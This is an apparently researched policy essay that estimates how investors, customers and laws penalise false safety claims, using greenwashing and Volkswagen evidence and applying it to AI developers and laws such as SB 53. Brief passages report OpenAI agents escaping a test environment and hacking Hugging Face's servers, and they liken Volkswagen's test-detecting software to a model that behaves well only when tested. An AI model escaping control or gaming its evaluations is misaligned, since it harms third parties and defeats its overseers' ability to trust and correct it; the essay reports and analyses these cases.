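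Two results count against the strong version of the theory. ESMA looked separately at controversies that mentioned legal matters, such as a lawsuit, a fine or a court, and found no significant effect for those either. And in Brendel and colleagues' study, prices fell after campaigners' allegations, when officials may not yet have acted. Investors might have been expecting officials to act, since regulators have begun to use campaigners' reports to find misleading claims. But Brendel and colleagues also found signs of weaker business results at companies accused over environmental claims, so investors may have been worried about losing customers.

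An official investigation may also matter because it makes the allegation more believable. A former employee might be mistaken or bitter, so some investors may have doubted the story in early August and changed their minds by the end of the month, after two regulators had started looking into it. In that case, they were reacting to the dishonesty after all, but only once they believed it had happened. More publicity would have a similar effect, because investors can't react to a story they have missed.

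The DWS case alone can't separate these explanations. A better test would compare how investors react to regulators' investigations and to equally convincing evidence from a source with no power to punish, such as a leaked internal audit. For now, the evidence best supports the modest conclusion that investors react to exposure when they think it will cost the company money. Official action is one of the clearest signs that it will. There is little evidence that investors punish a false claim for being dishonest.

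### What can be measured for AI

None of these studies covers AI safety claims, and researchers could not have run the most useful kind of study while OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares. Anthropic filed confidentially for a US listing on 1 June 2026, as Saini and Wang reported in *Anthropic moves toward IPO, stepping up race with OpenAI*. A funding round a few days earlier had valued it at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Reuters had reported in May that OpenAI was preparing a similar filing.

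By November, Anthropic had published an amended version of its filing, in which it told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Statements like this are useful for later research because, if outsiders contradict one after the shares start trading, researchers will know exactly what investors had been told and when they learned otherwise.

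Until then, the value of a private developer becomes public only when it raises money or sells shares, perhaps every few months. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to ArcaMax. A safety scandal that reduced that value by 2% in April would have cost shareholders about $17 billion. But by the next funding round, new products and customers would probably have changed the company's value by much more, so nobody could have found the scandal's effect in the new price.

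Cable and colleagues published their findings about OpenAI's rogue agents on 23 September 2026, and the breach of the Australian Medicare portal was public by the next day. Even if OpenAI's shares had been publicly traded, researchers would have struggled to separate the two stories' effects on the price.

Some other frontier developers belong to companies that are already publicly traded, such as Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet. xAI is part of SpaceX, which was preparing in June for a listing at a valuation of $1.75 trillion. Such parents have many other businesses, which makes investors' reactions to AI news harder to detect. Suppose a parent company is worth $3 trillion and a tenth of that depends on its AI models. If an exposed safety claim destroys 5% of the value of the AI business, shareholders lose $15 billion, but the share price falls by only 0.5%. With the daily variation assumed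 earlier, a researcher would need more than 100 such cases to find the effect. Finding no reaction in a parent's share price would therefore be weak evidence that investors don't care.

Researchers could start with the 1,901 AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to listed companies' filings. That is enough incidents to detect a fairly small average loss. But not every incident exposes a false claim. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice contradicts its developer's claims only if the developer had said it wouldn't give such advice, or would give it less often than it does. The most informative study would first collect specific safety claims and then look for the dates when outsiders credibly contradicted them.

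For now, anyone estimating an AI developer's loss has to rely on evidence from greenwashing cases. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion, the 0.34% loss that followed campaigners' allegations would be about $3.3 billion, while a fall like DWS's in August 2021 would be $164 billion. This range is too wide to be very useful. The lower figure may also be too high, since the largest companies in the greenwashing studies tended to lose a smaller percentage than the smallest ones.

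The DWS figure probably applies best where customers are paying for the thing the developer lied about. DWS's clients put money into its funds partly because of how it said it would invest. Similarly, a hospital might choose an AI model because its developer promised to protect patient records. Most customers do not buy a model for its refusal to help with biological weapons, so investors might expect fewer customers to leave over a false claim about that, unless governments got involved.

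The sharp fall in AI-related shares in autumn 2026 doesn't help to narrow the range. Reuters reported in November that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the US midterm results would slow data centre construction. None of these worries was about false safety claims. An event study from that period should compare a developer with other AI companies as well as with the whole market. Otherwise, if a developer was exposed on 5 November, when the Nasdaq index fell by 5.5%, an industry-wide fall might be mistaken for a penalty.

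That comparison would understate the penalty if one developer's exposure made investors doubt the safety claims of all its rivals. The rivals' shares would fall too, and the comparison would subtract their losses from the developer's own.

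## Measuring how customers react to exposure

When an exposed company's share price falls, part of the fall reflects investors' guess that customers will leave. Researchers can check that guess by studying customers directly, which also works for a developer with no traded shares. They can ask people what they think of a company that misled them, or measure what people buy afterwards.

Experiments and real cases can give very different impressions of how customers react to exposure. In experiments, people's opinion of the company falls sharply. After Volkswagen's diesel fraud, the best-documented real case, many buyers also avoided the company, but it delivered a record number of vehicles the following year.

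### An invented car and an invented scandal

In *Shades of green deception*, Janz, Jordanow and colleagues ran four experiments on a fictional electric car called the MetaTEC. In the first, 152 people read a newspaper report about its launch. One group's report didn't mention the environment. The second group's report said that making the car took 50% less of certain scarce metals and conflict minerals. The third group read the same claim and then another report, about a "MetaTEC scandal", revealing that the car used about as much of these materials as other electric cars. Everyone then rated the brand on a scale from 1 to 7.

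The brand scored 5.02 with no green claim, 5.12 with the claim and 3.19 after the exposure. The fall of 1.93 points is about 1.4 times the typical spread in people's ratings, a very large effect. The claim itself added only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. If these ratings were all that mattered to the company, the lie would break even at a 5% chance of exposure (0.10 divided by 1.93). That is low but still above the 3.4% chance that the media reported a missed emissions target.

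In the second experiment, people's rating of the car's quality fell from 5.02 to 3.84, although the scandal concerned only the materials used to make it. Similarly, a bank that learns its AI supplier lied about weapons tests might start to doubt the supplier's accuracy figures, which matter much more to the bank.

The third experiment varied the gap between what the maker promised and what it delivered. When the maker had promised to save 85% of the materials and saved only 10%, the brand's rating fell to 2.89. When it had promised 50% and saved 40%, the rating still fell from 5.05 to 4.03. The car that saved 40% was therefore rated about a point lower than the car sold without a green claim in the first experiment. If customers treat AI developers this way, a developer with decent but imperfect safeguards has a reason to say little about them.

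These results probably exaggerate what would happen in a market. Two of the four questions behind the brand rating asked how reliable and how trustworthy the brand was, and people who have just read that a company misled them will almost certainly give lower answers to both. Participants also had no experience of the brand, no rival cars to compare and no money to spend. Most importantly, everyone in the third group read about the scandal. If only one customer in ten had seen the story, the average rating would have fallen by about 0.2 points instead of 1.9.

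### Surveys of "perceived greenwashing"

A larger body of research uses surveys that don't involve an exposure. These typically ask people how strongly they agree that a brand misleads customers about the environment, and then how likely they are to buy from it. Janz and colleagues review many studies in this area, which link perceived greenwashing to weaker purchase intentions, lower satisfaction and less loyalty.

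Such correlations prove little about penalties. Someone whose oven broke down a month after the warranty ran out may distrust everything the manufacturer says, including its green claims, and refuse to buy from it again. The survey would record high perceived greenwashing and a low intention to buy, but the broken oven caused both. Some people are also suspicious of companies in general and will answer the same way whatever the company has done.

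Perceived greenwashing is also a poor measure of actual greenwashing. An honest company can score badly, and a successful liar will score well because nobody suspects it. Janz and colleagues avoided these problems by randomly choosing who would read about the scandal. Their experiments can therefore show that exposure changes opinions, but we need sales records to find out whether it changes purchases.

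### How Volkswagen's cars passed their tests

Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars as clean, and two of its group's models won Green Car of the Year awards in the United States. The claim was partly about nitrogen oxides, which are air pollutants that drivers cannot measure while driving.

*Sorting on the Used-Car Market After the Volkswagen Emission Scandal* (Strittmatter and Lechner, 2019) explains how Volkswagen's engine worked. A special catalytic converter stored nitrogen oxides and broke them down, but this required extra fuel and the converter wore out quickly. Software in the car detected when it was on a test stand and ran the emission controls at full strength. On the road, the software turned them down or off, and emissions reached up to 40 times the legal limit.

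Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by measuring cars' emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had asked them to test European diesels. *Product-Harm Crises and Spillover Effects* (Che, Katayama and Lee, 2023) reports that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within the limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency investigated for about a year and announced its findings on 18 September 2015. Volkswagen admitted that the software was in about 11 million cars. According to the company's *Annual Report 2025*, work on the software began in 2006.

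The fraud resembles one of the harder problems in AI safety, a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it. The university researchers needed only a car, a road and some measuring equipment to run their tests, and they didn't need Volkswagen's permission. But outsiders can't obtain a developer's internal model in the same way.

### What car buyers did

The first sales figures are hard to interpret. Fortune's *Here's How Volkswagen Did in Its Most Important Market in November* (2015) reports that the Volkswagen group's share of new cars in the European Union fell from 26.6% in November 2014 to 24.3% in November 2015. With its old share, the group would have sold about 9% more cars that month. But Daily Kanban's *#dieselgate costs VW market share. Does it really?* (2015) notes that Volkswagen had stopped selling the affected diesels in the second half of October and had been growing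 more slowly than the market even before the scandal. Some of the lost sales may have been to customers who wanted a Volkswagen but couldn't get one.

Kuo and Shu (2021), in *The Impact of Volkswagen Dieselgate on the Taiwanese Automotive Market*, addressed part of this problem by comparing the change in Volkswagen's registrations with the change for other brands over the same months. They report that Volkswagen's sales to private buyers fell by 23% to 44% in the year after the announcement, depending on the comparison. They treated changes in logarithms as percentages, and the correct conversion gives a fall of 21% to 36%, which is still severe. But the effect was largest in the first quarter and disappeared after a year.

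Kuo and Shu found that the Volkswagen scandal did not significantly change sales of two other German brands, BMW and Mercedes-Benz, in Taiwan. An American study by Bachmann and colleagues found that it reduced both brands' sales. Kuo and Shu suggest that a strong reputation protects a brand, since BMW and Mercedes-Benz sold far more cars than Volkswagen in Taiwan but about the same number in the United States. If they are right, a rival's scandal is more likely to hurt a small AI developer than a market leader.

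Used cars provide more evidence, because researchers can separate the cars with software for cheating emissions tests from the rest. *The Impact of Environmental Fraud on the Used Car Market* (Ater and Yoseph, 2018) found that asking prices for the manipulated cars in Israel fell by 6% and the number sold fell by 18%. Strittmatter and Lechner studied 1.1 million German adverts and found lower asking prices only for the Volkswagen diesels most likely to contain the software.

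Those buyers may have had selfish reasons to pay less, since a manipulated car needed a repair that took up the owner's time and might make parts of the exhaust system wear out sooner. Che and colleagues' study of American eBay auctions is more revealing because it covers Volkswagens that had not been manipulated. Compared with other makes, prices fell by 14% for older diesels and 9% for petrol cars. These cars needed no repair, so buyers seem to have valued the brand itself less. They may have disliked the dishonesty or suspected that Volkswagen was hiding other faults.

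| Study | Market | Cars | Change after exposure | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuo and Shu | New cars, Taiwan | All Volkswagens, private buyers | Sales down 21–36% | About a year |
| Kuo and Shu | New cars, Taiwan | All Volkswagens, business buyers | No significant change | – |
| Ater and Yoseph | Used cars, Israel | Manipulated diesels | Asking prices down 6%, sales down 18% | Data cover one year |
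| Strittmatter and Lechner | Used-car adverts, Germany | Diesels likely to be manipulated | Lower asking prices, more cars on offer | Data cover seven months |
| Che and colleagues | eBay auctions, United States | Volkswagens that had not cheated | Diesel prices down 14%, petrol down 9% | More than a month; data cover 11 months |

The eBay result is the best sign in these studies that customers punish a company for lying, and not only for the harm the lie does them. However, the German adverts showed no such fall in asking prices for diesels without the software, and prices for the newest ones rose.

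A fall in used-car prices also penalizes the company only indirectly, if at all. The average petrol Volkswagen in the eBay sample sold for $4,852, so a 9% fall cost its owner about $440. Volkswagen had been paid for that car years before, and it loses money only if buyers of new cars expect a lower resale price and therefore pay less or choose another make.

### What customers cost Volkswagen, and what the law cost it

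Volkswagen Group's customers hardly seem to have punished it in 2016. Volkswagen's *Summary of business development and economic position* reports that the group delivered a record 10.3 million vehicles that year, 3.7% more than in 2015. Volkswagen also reports that the Volkswagen brand's deliveries rose by 2.8% worldwide but fell by 2.0% in Western Europe. Sales might have grown faster without the scandal, and the totals don't show how far the company had to cut prices to keep its customers.

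The Volkswagen brand's operating profit fell from €2.1 billion to €1.9 billion, excluding the scandal's special costs. Volkswagen attributes the fall to causes including lower volumes, exchange rates and the extra marketing it needed because of the diesel affair. Even if customers' anger explained the whole fall, the loss would be €200 million.

Fines and settlements cost Volkswagen far more than lost sales did. By early 2020 they had reached €31.3 billion, with another €4.1 billion expected over two years, according to Reuters' *Volkswagen expects 4.1 billion euros more in diesel-related costs by 2021*. Suppose that without the scandal the Volkswagen brand would have sold another 150,000 cars in Western Europe in 2016, about 10% more than it did, at a profit of €5,000 each. The lost profit would be €750 million, or 2.4% of the €31.3 billion. Even a loss four times as large would be less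 than a tenth of that bill.

Customers received much of the legal money, but through legal claims rather than by taking their business elsewhere. How much they got depended on where they lived. In the United States, Volkswagen agreed to pay about $15 billion over about 480,000 cars, or roughly $31,000 per car, including buybacks of many of them. Owners also got between $5,000 and $10,000 each in compensation. In Germany, where Volkswagen had sold 2.4 million cars with the software, by mid-2019 the law had not forced the company to buy any back or pay notable compensation, as Strittmatter and Lechner report.

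The legal costs have also lasted much longer than the fall in sales. In May 2025 a German court convicted four people of fraud over the engine, though all four have appealed. In February 2026 prosecutors in Paris indicted the company, which denies the charges. A French consumer group is suing on behalf of up to a million drivers. The legal costs had become small by 2025, and Volkswagen put them at €0.1 billion for that year.

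Volkswagen's total loss is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI developer would lose from customers' reactions alone. The emission limits were law, an agency could enforce them, and each victim had an identifiable car. Few AI safety claims meet all three conditions.

### ChatGPT and the Pentagon

AI customers have had some chances to react to bad news. In late February 2026, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that the Pentagon had accepted limits similar to Anthropic's, but people on social media still urged users to delete ChatGPT.

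*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) uses data from the analytics company Sensor Tower to report that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in one day, on Saturday 28 February. One-star reviews rose by 775% the same day. Over the four days to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month. Claude went to the top of Apple's US app chart, and on 2 March Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time.

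These percentages probably make the damage to OpenAI sound worse than it was. Lee does not say how many people deleted the app. If one user in 2,000 deletes it on an ordinary day, a rise of 295% brings that to about one in 500. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday, but many people presumably use it less at weekends. Lee puts the fall from the previous week at 2%. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's.

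Lee's figures stop on 3 March, when uninstalls were still climbing. They cannot show whether the people who left came back within a month, as some of Volkswagen's buyers did within a year. Axios also called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

The episode shows that some AI users will act on their values when it is easy. Deleting an app takes seconds, a good alternative was free, and people knew from the news what each company had decided. But nobody had exposed a false claim. OpenAI had announced the deal itself, so users did not need an investigator to discover it or an expert to explain it. A report that a developer had overstated its tests for biological weapons would be much harder to follow, and there might be no rival that had visibly done better.

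### Grok's growth during a scandal

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gained users during a safety scandal. At the start of 2026, news broke that it would produce undressed images of real people, including minors, on request. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) cites figures from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that Grok's daily downloads rose from about 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January, and that its share of daily US users of chatbot apps rose from 12.0% in December to 15.2% in January.

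Grok had already been growing fast, from 1.6% in January 2025, by an average of a little under one percentage point a month. Its gain of 3.2 points the following January was more than three times that rate. Some of the new users may have come for the images, while others may have heard of Grok for the first time. The figures don't separate these groups, and they end in January, so they don't show how many new users stayed.

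This case is an even less direct test of a false safety claim than the ChatGPT episode. Users could try the unsafe feature for themselves, and it evidently attracted some of them. The people harmed were those in the pictures, who mostly weren't the ones choosing the app. A model that helps with weapons would also mostly harm people who hadn't chosen to use it.

Grok's growth suggests that some developers could gain customers from exposure instead of losing them, which would reduce *L*. News that a model has weak safeguards also advertises it to people who want weak safeguards, including ordinary users who are tired of refusals. A developer that sells mainly to hospitals and banks would gain little from that publicity.

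### Business customers

Unlike individual users, business customers can demand test results and security documents before signing and write safety promises into the contract. It would be reasonable to expect them to punish a false claim more severely than the public does.

The evidence from cars suggests the opposite. Kuo and Shu found that business buyers, which included taxi drivers, leasing firms and transport companies, did not significantly change their purchases of Volkswagens after the scandal. The estimates range from a rise of 8% to a fall of 18%, so some reaction is possible, but there was no sudden drop like the one among private buyers. Long-term contracts probably don't explain this, since the pattern lasted for more than two years. Kuo and Shu think these buyers care mainly about fuel, maintenance and reliability, which the fraud did not affect much.

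In Israel, too, the fall in used-car sales came almost entirely from private sellers. Sales by companies and leasing firms hardly changed. Ater and Yoseph suggest that businesses could reassure buyers with a warranty, which private sellers could not offer.

This fits the finding that purchasing managers offered no more for certified products than for products with unsupported green claims. Professional buyers seem careful about what affects their own costs and fairly indifferent to the rest. A hospital would therefore probably react more strongly to an AI supplier's lie about patient records than to one about biological weapons.

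Leaving is also harder for a business than for someone using an app. Suppose a bank would have to spend $2 million to switch models, mostly on rebuilding its software and repeating its own checks. It will stay unless the exposed lie would cost it more than that, for example through trouble with its regulator or its own angry customers. A competitor could make switching more likely by paying part of that $2 million.

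Some business customers want fewer safeguards. The Pentagon could read Anthropic's terms, objected to them, and took its contract elsewhere when Anthropic refused to change them. The refusal also brought Anthropic a burst of consumer downloads.

Contract terms can make businesses care about a problem they would otherwise pass on to someone else. Strittmatter and Lechner found that most of the lasting increase in Volkswagen diesels advertised in Germany came from professional dealers who offered no warranty. Dealers who did offer one, and so would have had to pay for faults themselves, showed a significant increase in only one of the seven months. A bank buying AI could create a similar incentive for its supplier with a clause guaranteeing that the developer's published safety statements are accurate. If one proved false, the bank could cancel the contract without paying for the remaining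 years, even if the false statement had done it no harm.

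## Finding out what the law adds

A clause like that protects only the bank that negotiated it, while laws against misleading claims also protect customers who never bargain with the seller. The law cost Volkswagen far more than its customers did. But Volkswagen had also broken emission limits, and a company that only makes a false claim may face a much weaker law.

### How to read a claims law

The maximum fine matters little if nobody can win a case, so it is better to start with who has to prove what. Suppose a soap maker prints "breaks down within 28 days" on its bottles. Under one law, a regulator has to prove that the soap doesn't, so it must pay for a laboratory test and defend the result in court. Under another, the company has to prove that it does, and the regulator only has to ask for the test.

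It also matters whether the law requires a company to have proof before it makes a claim. If it does, a company that makes a claim about its soap without testing it breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true. Who may sue matters too, because a regulator with 20 staff will bring few cases, while rivals, customers and campaign groups could bring many more.

The burden of proof mainly affects who pays the laboratory when the claim is about soap, but it could decide the case when the claim is that an AI model has no hidden goals. The developer is fairly safe if the state has to prove that claim false, because outsiders would struggle to do so. If the developer has to prove it true, it probably can't lawfully make the claim at all.

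In the test of when a false claim pays, fines raise the loss from exposure, and powers to demand documents raise the chance of exposure. In the invented example of the AI developer, exposure cost $100 million and the lie broke even at a 25% chance of exposure. An extra fine of $1 million would lower that break-even chance only to 24.8%. If the actual chance of exposure were 10%, a new law would have to add more than $150 million to the loss to deter the lie.

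### Green claims in December 2026

Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, tightened the European Union's general law on unfair commercial practices. It bans vague claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can show recognised excellent environmental performance. It also bans claims that a product is carbon neutral if they rely on offsets. Shell's claim that its fuel was carbon neutral would now break that rule in the Netherlands, and no one would need to establish what would have happened to the forests without Shell's money.

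A company that advertises its future environmental performance now needs a detailed public plan with measurable targets, and an independent expert must regularly check its progress. Under the older law the directive amends, courts and authorities can also require a company to prove its factual claims, and treat a claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate.

The proposed Green Claims Directive would have gone further by requiring accredited independent bodies to verify environmental claims before companies published them, according to *From Symbolic to Substantive Legitimacy* (Dutordoir, Struyfs and van Brenk, 2026). In June 2025, shortly before the final round of negotiations, the European Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal because of the administrative burden. As of January 2026, the proposal had not become law and its future was uncertain.

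Until April 2025, the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to go to court to penalize a company for misleading consumers. It can now decide cases itself and impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Its first cases under these powers were about pricing, not green claims. The advertising code also requires companies to hold evidence before they publish a factual claim, but the Advertising Standards Authority, which applies the code, cannot impose fines.

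Canada put the burden of proof on companies in June 2024. A company that advertises a product's environmental benefits must have tested them properly beforehand. For claims about the business as a whole, such as "net zero by 2050", it had to substantiate them using an "internationally recognized methodology". A later amendment, announced with the November 2025 budget, dropped the methodology requirement and stopped private parties from bringing cases over claims about a business, but the company still has to prove those claims.

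In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. Its Green Guides, last revised in 2012, explain how the FTC applies this requirement to environmental claims, but they are not binding. The FTC can't usually fine a company for a first deceptive claim unless the company broke a specific rule or had notice that the FTC had already found such claims deceptive. Consumers and competitors can sue under other laws.

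| Law | Who must prove what | Proof needed before the claim? | Who may act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Directive 2024/825 | Authorities can make the company prove its facts | For some claims, such as general green wording and future plans | Authorities, and in many countries consumer groups and competitors | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, in large cross-border cases |
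| EU, Green Claims Directive (not adopted) | The company | Yes, with an independent check | Mainly national authorities | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
| United Kingdom | The CMA must show that the claim misleads | Yes, under the advertising code | The CMA and other enforcers; misled consumers in some cases | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Canada | The company | Yes | The Competition Bureau; private parties for some claims | C$10 million (C$15 million for repeat cases) or three times the gain, whichever is higher; 3% of worldwide revenue if the gain is unclear |
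| United States, FTC | The FTC must show that the claim was deceptive or lacked a reasonable basis | Yes | The FTC; others under separate laws | About $53,000 per violation, only in certain cases |

Canada's penalty follows the break-even test most closely, because it grows with the company's gain. But a penalty of three times the gain deters a lie only if the company has more than a one-in-three chance of paying it. The chance that the media reported a missed emissions target was 3.4%.

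Companies have usually paid much less than these maximums. Keurig agreed in 2022 to pay a C$3 million penalty in Canada over claims that its coffee pods were recyclable. That year, Walmart and Kohl's agreed to pay the FTC a total of $5.5 million for selling rayon as environmentally friendly bamboo. Italy's competition authority fined the fashion retailer Shein €1 million in 2025 over its environmental claims. In a rare larger case, DWS paid German prosecutors €25 million in 2025, on top of its American fine.

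Some cases depend on who is allowed to bring them. Campaign groups sued the oil company TotalEnergies in Paris, and in October 2025 the court ruled that the company had misled consumers about its plans to become carbon neutral and ordered it to remove the statements. If the law had let only a regulator enforce it, the groups could have done no more than file a complaint, which the regulator might not have acted on.

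### What investors made of the Green Claims Directive

If investors had expected the Green Claims Directive to be costly, share prices should have fallen as it came closer to adoption. Dutordoir and colleagues tested this on 2,885 companies listed in the EU. They picked six dates between March 2023 and June 2024 when news, such as the European Parliament's vote in favour, made adoption more likely. They measured the companies' combined abnormal return on those dates, using share prices outside Europe as the benchmark.

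They found no significant average price reaction on any single date or across all six, and the result was the same with a three-day window. Prices also did not react significantly to two pieces of news in 2025 that made adoption less likely, including the announcement of the planned withdrawal.

A modest effect is still possible. Shares in all 2,885 companies were reacting to the same six announcements, so they are not independent tests, and ordinary market movements on those six days could hide a small gain or loss. Investors may also have expected some of the news.

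The results differed among the 1,524 companies for which Dutordoir and colleagues had enough data. Companies with a past greenwashing incident did better than others on the six dates, as did companies in industries that depend on government contracts. Companies with more debt did worse. Dutordoir and colleagues think the directive would have made distrusted companies' claims more believable, and that investors welcomed this.

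This explanation is plausible, but one of their results weakens it. The advantage came from companies accused of fraud over actual environmental damage, such as understating an oil spill. Companies accused only of misleading environmental communication, the behaviour the directive was meant to stop, had no significant advantage.

The study doesn't estimate what a company would lose if a regulator caught it lying, because none of the six announcements exposed a company for doing so. But it suggests that investors saw little cost in making companies check their claims before publishing them. An AI developer that says compulsory checks would ruin it should therefore explain why its position is so different. One reason may be that it is much harder to check whether a model is safe than whether a bottle is recycled.

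### When the threat of punishment leads to silence

A company can avoid making a misleading claim by telling the truth or by saying nothing. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models this choice. Companies in the model can't lie outright, but they can publish good results and leave out bad ones. An activist may investigate, and penalizes any company that left out bad results it knew about. Readers can't assume that a silent company is hiding something, because it may not know the results itself.

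In a simple version with invented numbers, a company has one good result and one bad one. Publishing both would earn it $50 million, publishing only the good one would earn $70 million, and publishing neither would earn $55 million, because readers give it the benefit of the doubt. Without a penalty, the company publishes only the good result. If the expected penalty for doing so is $25 million, selective publishing is worth only $45 million, and the company's best choice is to publish nothing. The penalty stops the greenwashing, but readers lose the good result and still don't know about the bad one.

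The outcome changes if readers already distrust the company. Suppose it would earn only $40 million by staying silent, and the other figures stay the same. The same penalty would now lead it to publish both results. This fits Lyon and Maxwell's finding that companies with good reputations are the ones likely to go quiet. For AI, this suggests that heavier penalties for selective claims could silence the developers that customers trust most.

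Canada has the clearest examples of companies going quiet. When the 2024 rules became law, the Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands producers, removed almost everything from its website and blamed uncertainty about the new rules. In 2025 the Royal Bank of Canada dropped its sustainable finance target and decided not to publish a measure of how much it financed clean energy compared with fossil fuels, citing the same law. The government later gave this kind of silence as a reason for softening the rules.

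These cases show that the law changed what companies published, but not whether readers were worse off. The Competition Bureau was already investigating the Pathways Alliance's advertising after a complaint from Greenpeace. If the Alliance's claims were misleading, the law was supposed to make them disappear. The bank's decision looks like a bigger loss, because investors could have used the measure to compare it with other banks.

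Companies also keep quiet for other reasons. In a 2022 survey by the climate consultancy South Pole, about a quarter of companies with science-based climate targets did not plan to publicise them. Most of the strict rules did not exist yet, so fear of them can't fully explain the silence. Complete silence is also rare among large companies. Dutordoir and colleagues used an AI assistant to search for environmental claims made in 2022 by 60 companies chosen at random from their sample, and it found at least one for every company. A company under legal pressure is more likely to drop its most specific claims than to stop talking about the environment.

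### California's law on catastrophic risk

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, applies directly to AI safety claims. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bars developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers, with revenue above $500 million a year, must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

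A risk is "catastrophic" here only if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. The law would cover a false claim that a model gives no help with biological weapons, and many false claims about the security of model weights. It usually would not cover a false error rate or an exaggerated claim about protecting teenagers.

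Only large developers face penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). A developer with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in that much about every 18 minutes. The state's attorney general enforces the law, so a misled hospital can't sue for the penalty. It is still unclear how courts will count violations, and a false statement repeated in ten documents might count once or ten times.

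An earlier version of the bill was stricter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, all to address opponents' concerns. The law therefore relies mostly on what developers report about themselves. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

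No penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public in the law's first eleven months, but there has been at least one public accusation. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that these seemed to be missing.

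OpenAI disputed this. It told Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the framework required the extra safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so this remains an allegation. The dispute also shows a weakness in a law that holds companies to promises they wrote themselves, because vague wording makes a broken promise harder to prove.

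The law's reporting rules did not cover the best-known incident of the year either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. Most of the law's reportable incidents involve death, injury or a full-scale catastrophe.

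### Similar rules in New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties for false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53, according to Ziosi.

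The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with revenue of $30 billion, the maximum fine would be $900 million.

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

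The AI Act punishes a developer for breaking its safety duties or giving the Commission misleading information. It doesn't generally ban misleading statements to customers about safety. But a developer may be less willing to exaggerate in public if the AI Office holds a more honest report, because an official could compare the public claim with the report.

### Using ordinary consumer law

The largest American cases so far rely on much older laws. On 16 November 2026, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, California sued the company. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

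The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control with constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack. No court has yet decided who is right.

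The state may have preferred the older laws because they offer more remedies and can lead to larger penalties. It wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations at that rate would match SB 53's $1 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants, based on about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

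California also treats state enforcers and private plaintiffs differently. A customer who sues over false advertising has to prove the claim is false or misleading, and can't win just by showing that the company lacks evidence. The attorney general, however, can demand the evidence behind a factual advertising claim. This power may matter more than the fine when outsiders can't test the claim.

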